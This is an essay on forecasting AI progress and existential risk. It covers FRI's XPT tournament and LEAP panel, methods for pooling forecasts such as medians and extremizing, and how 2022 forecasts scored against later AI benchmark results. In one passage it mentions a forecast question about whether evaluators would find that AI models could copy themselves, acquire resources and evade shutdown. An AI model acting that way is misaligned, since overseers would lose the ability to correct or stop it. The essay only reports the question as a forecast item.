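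Some participants blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with near-anonymous teammates, and the organisers had asked each of them to cover at least 15 of the 59 questions. FRI tested this explanation in a smaller project with 22 people, which Karger describes in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). One group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. After each participant had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, the two groups largely understood each other's arguments but had barely converged.

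They also looked for short-run questions of the kind the 2022 paper had recommended. The best one was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap by 2030. One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected their estimate to move by less than 0.01 percentage points on average.

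The two groups were closer on the distant future. The worried group put the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement is about timing, so it would be odd to read the sceptics' 0.1% as a judgement that AI is safe.

### What FRI kept from the Good Judgment Project

FRI kept GJP's poll format, its teams, and its practice of recruiting people with proven records. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock preferred polls to markets partly because GJP's polls had done better on long-running questions. FRI added written explanations and prizes for persuasion, and used reciprocal scores when outcomes were too far away. Instead of using the last part of GJP's formula, it publishes each group's median, apparently without extremizing, and does not combine superforecasters' and experts' forecasts into a single weighted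 number.

In their work on reciprocal scoring, Karger, Monrad and colleagues use medians because a few outliers can distort a mean. Outliers can dominate the mean of extinction forecasts. Among nonzero XPT forecasts of the chance of AI extinction by 2100, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was about 37%. The next table pools both groups' forecasts by converting each into a constant annual risk, combining the annual risks, and compounding the result over 78 years.

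| Method | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 9% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

The same forecasts give a risk of 9% or 0.4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Without the conversion to annual risks, the mean would be somewhat below 9%. The calculation leaves out seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Including them would hardly change the mean or the median, but it would make the geometric mean of odds zero.

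The median is a reasonable choice for describing what a typical participant thinks, but it is less suitable for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If one forecaster in ten has good reason to say 30%, that alone contributes three percentage points to the expected risk, yet the median may not reflect it.

Extremizing would have made the disagreement look much larger. With the theoretical factor of 1.73 and no base rate, the experts' 3% would become 0.24% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 0.007%, making the experts' figure almost 40 times the superforecasters' instead of eight times. FRI was probably right not to extremize, because, as the example of the basket of 99 fair coins showed, there is no reason to trust this adjustment when an event starts out unlikely.

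The idea has also reached AI forecasting from other sources. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses an example from Tetlock in which ten advisers each tell President Obama that a raid on Osama bin Laden has a 70% chance of success. If their evidence differs, he should be more confident than any of them. This reasoning is sound for the raid if the president would have put the chance near 50% before hearing from them, but it doesn't justify lowering a group of already low forecasts for a new technology.

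### Superforecasters or experts

Reporting the groups separately leaves readers to decide how much weight to give each one. Even with equal weights, the result depends on the averaging method. The mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%.

The first reason to favor the superforecasters is their record, but the experts may also have been unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. AI specialists know more about AI, but forecasting extinction also requires judgments about war, governments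 and how well people survive in remote places, where their training helps less.

Anchoring may have inflated the experts' numbers too. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. In FRI's parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the question asked for odds and gave low-probability examples, instead of asking for a percentage. An FRI employee thought such effects would be weaker among the tournament's participants, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. Anchoring could also have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others saw the published 10% as the highest respectable answer and didn't want to go above it.

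The experts' defenders reply that the superforecasters earned their record on different questions, mostly geopolitical ones with horizons of up to about two years. Educated people already know the basics of geopolitics, and there are plenty of historical base rates. AI is more technical, the systems in question don't exist yet, and there is no good list of similar cases for estimating base rates. One superforecaster who took part thought many colleagues saw recent progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before, but couldn't persuade them to look more closely.

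Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates of AI risk. Another commenter on the announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community had both done very well in forecasting contests and gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were only a couple of examples, chosen by someone who shares their concern.

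Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, seem to offer a way to choose between forecasts, and the forecasters with the best scores gave lower numbers. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median chance of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

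These results would deserve a lot of weight if people who are better at predicting opinions over the long run were also better at predicting events, but there is no evidence yet that they are. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's opinions rather than from being better at predicting events.

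GJP would have weighted the two sides by past accuracy. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would give neither side much of an advantage. Until that changes, reporting each side's median separately is more informative than combining them with weights nobody can justify.

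### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT collected forecasts up to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. This lets researchers track how forecasts change as AI develops and score short-run forecasts as the outcomes become known.

FRI reports medians for most LEAP questions, but uses means where a set of probabilities has to add up to 100%. Medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60. The medians are 30, 30 and 10, which add up to 70%. The means are 33, 40 and 27, which add up to 100%. However, one person with an unusual view influences a mean more than a median, as the third person does here with the figure for rapid progress.

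In LEAP's best-known result, experts' average forecast was that 23% of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" AI progress as the best description of what had happened. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect that many colleagues to see it differently. So could an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be nearly unanimous either way. The average therefore can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

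For numerical quantities, FRI also pools the experts' whole probability distributions. A pooled distribution can be wide because individual experts are unsure or because confident experts disagree. Its variance is the average variance within each expert's forecast plus the variance between the experts' central estimates. In LEAP, disagreement between experts makes up about half of the pooled variance. If the experts all agreed on the central estimate but were each as unsure as they are now, the pool's standard deviation would shrink by about 30%. A median forecast alone shows neither kind of uncertainty, and a reader who sees only the pooled range may assume that every expert is that unsure.

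## What scored AI forecasts show

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute used to check the 2022 forecasts. The 38 questions concerned AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. But the median did not beat a simple formula that extends the recent trend, and there is only weak evidence that it beat a formula that assumes no change. Individual forecasters beat neither formula. FRI notes that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and such questions favour simple formulas.

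Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

### The AI questions

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The tournament included questions on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). Another question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, before and after extremizing from 50% by the theoretical factor of 1.73.

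| Outcome | Superforecasters | Extremized | Experts | Extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 9.5% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 1.2% | 25% | 13% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 8.4% | 43.5% | 39% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% | 1.6% |

Every original probability was below 50%, so extremizing would have made every miss worse. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score would have risen only from 1.91 to 1.99, but their logarithmic score would have fallen from −3.8 to −6.5.

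Extremizing would have worsened the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad question, but not necessarily their total across all 38 questions, because it would have improved low forecasts of events that did not happen. Under the Brier score, the gains from extremizing about 17 forecasts of 5% for such events would cancel the extra loss on the Olympiad. Under the logarithmic score, it would take about 60. The logarithmic score is the better choice for anyone who cares mainly about rare, important surprises.

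The XPT was not the first contest in which forecasters underestimated AI progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. They underestimated it again in a follow-up for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and experts' forecasts were lower still. Both groups also underestimated progress in the XPT, but there the experts were closer.

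### How a good average can still miss

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If forecasters' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the variance to 1% of a single forecast's. If ρ is 0.3, about 31% remains, and adding more forecasters barely helps because the variance can't fall below 30%.

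Averaging forecasts does not reduce a bias that all the forecasters share. Suppose a hundred people forecast a benchmark score and share a bias of 20 points too low. Their individual errors vary around that bias with a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.3. The root mean squared error is then 25 points for a typical individual and still about 22 for the group's average. The average will be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts but still badly wrong, much as the XPT median was on AI.

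Extremizing can't fix this, because it corrects for forecasters each having evidence that the others lack. If their average log-odds are too low by 1 because they all misjudge the pace of AI research, multiplying the average by 1.73 increases that part of the error to 1.73.

### Hard programming problems

Some forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey can already be compared with events. The survey's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

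The jump was smaller than it sounds. According to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost 7 percentage points. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the best score on any one set depends partly on luck. FRI will still count the highest score, so the answer can't now be below 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters had not expected slow progress and had forecast at least 60% by 2030.

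### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. This length, called the time horizon, depends heavily on the rate chosen. In August 2025, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the growth that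 panelists expected by December had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey's opening, and another 10% increase would exceed the experts' median forecast.

METR's more recent headline figure is not comparable because it is for 50% success on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and in spring 2026 the leading 50% and 80% horizons were about 12 hours and 1.5 hours, a ratio of eight. At these ratios, 27 hours at 50% would be between 3.4 and 5 hours at 80%. The panel's medians will therefore probably prove too low, though perhaps not by much.

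METR's time horizon measurements are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human working times were systematically wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, so a forecast of how fast horizons grow is easier to test than a forecast of a specific number of hours.

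In the same survey, superforecasters did not always expect slower AI progress than experts. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

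In 2025, FRI asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

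AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, produced by an internal system, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

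Even so, the forecast for 2027 may score well. FRI's question depends on credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution or substantially helped to find one. According to MathWorld's summary of the prize rules, the institute won't consider a solution until two years after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If FRI waits for that process, neither proof can count before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the experts' 10% will look sensible, even though AI had done the work more than a year before the deadline. But FRI could accept an earlier statement from the institute, since the question doesn't explicitly require a prize.

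Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure was about twice either group's median. In setting it, he was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland suspected that some panelists had never seen the statement and that others had given more weight to the prize rules.

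A median of 20% could reflect doubts about AI, about how fast a committee would act, or both. The theory of extremizing assumes that forecasters have different evidence about the same event, but some of these forecasters may have been forecasting different events. Extremizing the median away from 50% would have lowered it to about 8%.

Another small crowd had similar expectations. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance that AI would solve one before 2030, although that question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

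### How much the misses prove

Events forecast at 20% should happen one time in five, so the proofs don't show that the panel's 2030 forecast was unreasonable, though they do count in favour of people who gave higher numbers. If the 2030 question resolves "yes", someone who said 60% will have given that outcome three times the median expert's probability. That is a fair reason to trust that person somewhat more on similar questions, but a weak reason to ignore the median expert.

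The XPT's four AI misses are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four independent misses would be, because larger models and better training raised scores on all of these tests together. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 2.3% chance of all four. The evidence in favour of the experts would then be much closer to what a single question provides, a ratio of between two and four to one.

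Timing also affects which mistakes appear first. The 33% forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro failed as soon as one model reached that score. If the median expert had forecast 90% for 2030, nobody could have shown that this was too high until the end of that year. Early results from a panel with long deadlines will therefore contain more underestimates than overestimates, even if the panel is unbiased.

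Forecasts of very fast progress have also failed when their dates were near enough to check. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that METR's 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. A commenter on tdo's post noted that a fast-growth curve from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the record was still 1.5 hours.

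Forecasters can also declare a miss too soon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already above the long-run trend. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the 24 she forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

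XPT participants overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on both questions, though they were more accurate on AI. Adjusting all technology forecasts towards faster progress would have made these forecasts worse.

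Superforecasters and experts seem to have tended to underestimate what AI can do on tests with checkable answers, and their forecasts for the next such test should probably be adjusted upward somewhat. It is much less clear how far this should change estimates of catastrophe. Even assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070, XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction at only 1%, so someone who shares their other views could accept that they underestimated the speed of AI progress and still put the risk far below the experts' 6%.

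### Accuracy over decades

FRI found no statistically significant correlation between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. A weak relationship could still exist, because noise in the scores shrinks the measured correlation. If XPT scores are about as noisy as GJP's, where forecasters' ranks in successive seasons had a correlation of 0.38, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.18. The XPT result does rule out a strong relationship fairly well, and performance weighting would need a strong relationship to make much difference.

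There is also little evidence that forecasts stay accurate over long periods. A typical GJP question was open for only a few months, yet untrained individuals had over 40% less error in the last week than in the first. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence over decades. It scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

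This suggests that domain knowledge can remain useful for a long time, but only in some fields. The study used variables that rarely change, chosen to give forecasters a reasonable chance. AI capabilities have changed a great deal within single years, so the study's results may be too encouraging for AI forecasting.

Fitting weights and extremizing factors to short-range AI questions, because long-range ones haven't resolved, can produce absurd results. All four AI outcomes in the XPT happened, and both groups had given each of them less than a 50% chance. The extremizing factor that best fits those four results is negative, so it would turn every forecast below 50% into one above 50%. Applying it to the same people's forecasts of human extinction would make extinction appear likely, based only on how well language models did on exams.

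Adding more benchmark questions would have limited value, because the formula for correlated errors applies to questions as well as people. If a forecaster's errors on different AI benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand benchmarks provide no more information about that person's general bias than three or four independent questions would. Researchers would need questions about other kinds of outcomes, such as wages, accidents and government responses, over several time horizons.

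The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and FRI hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risk. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.
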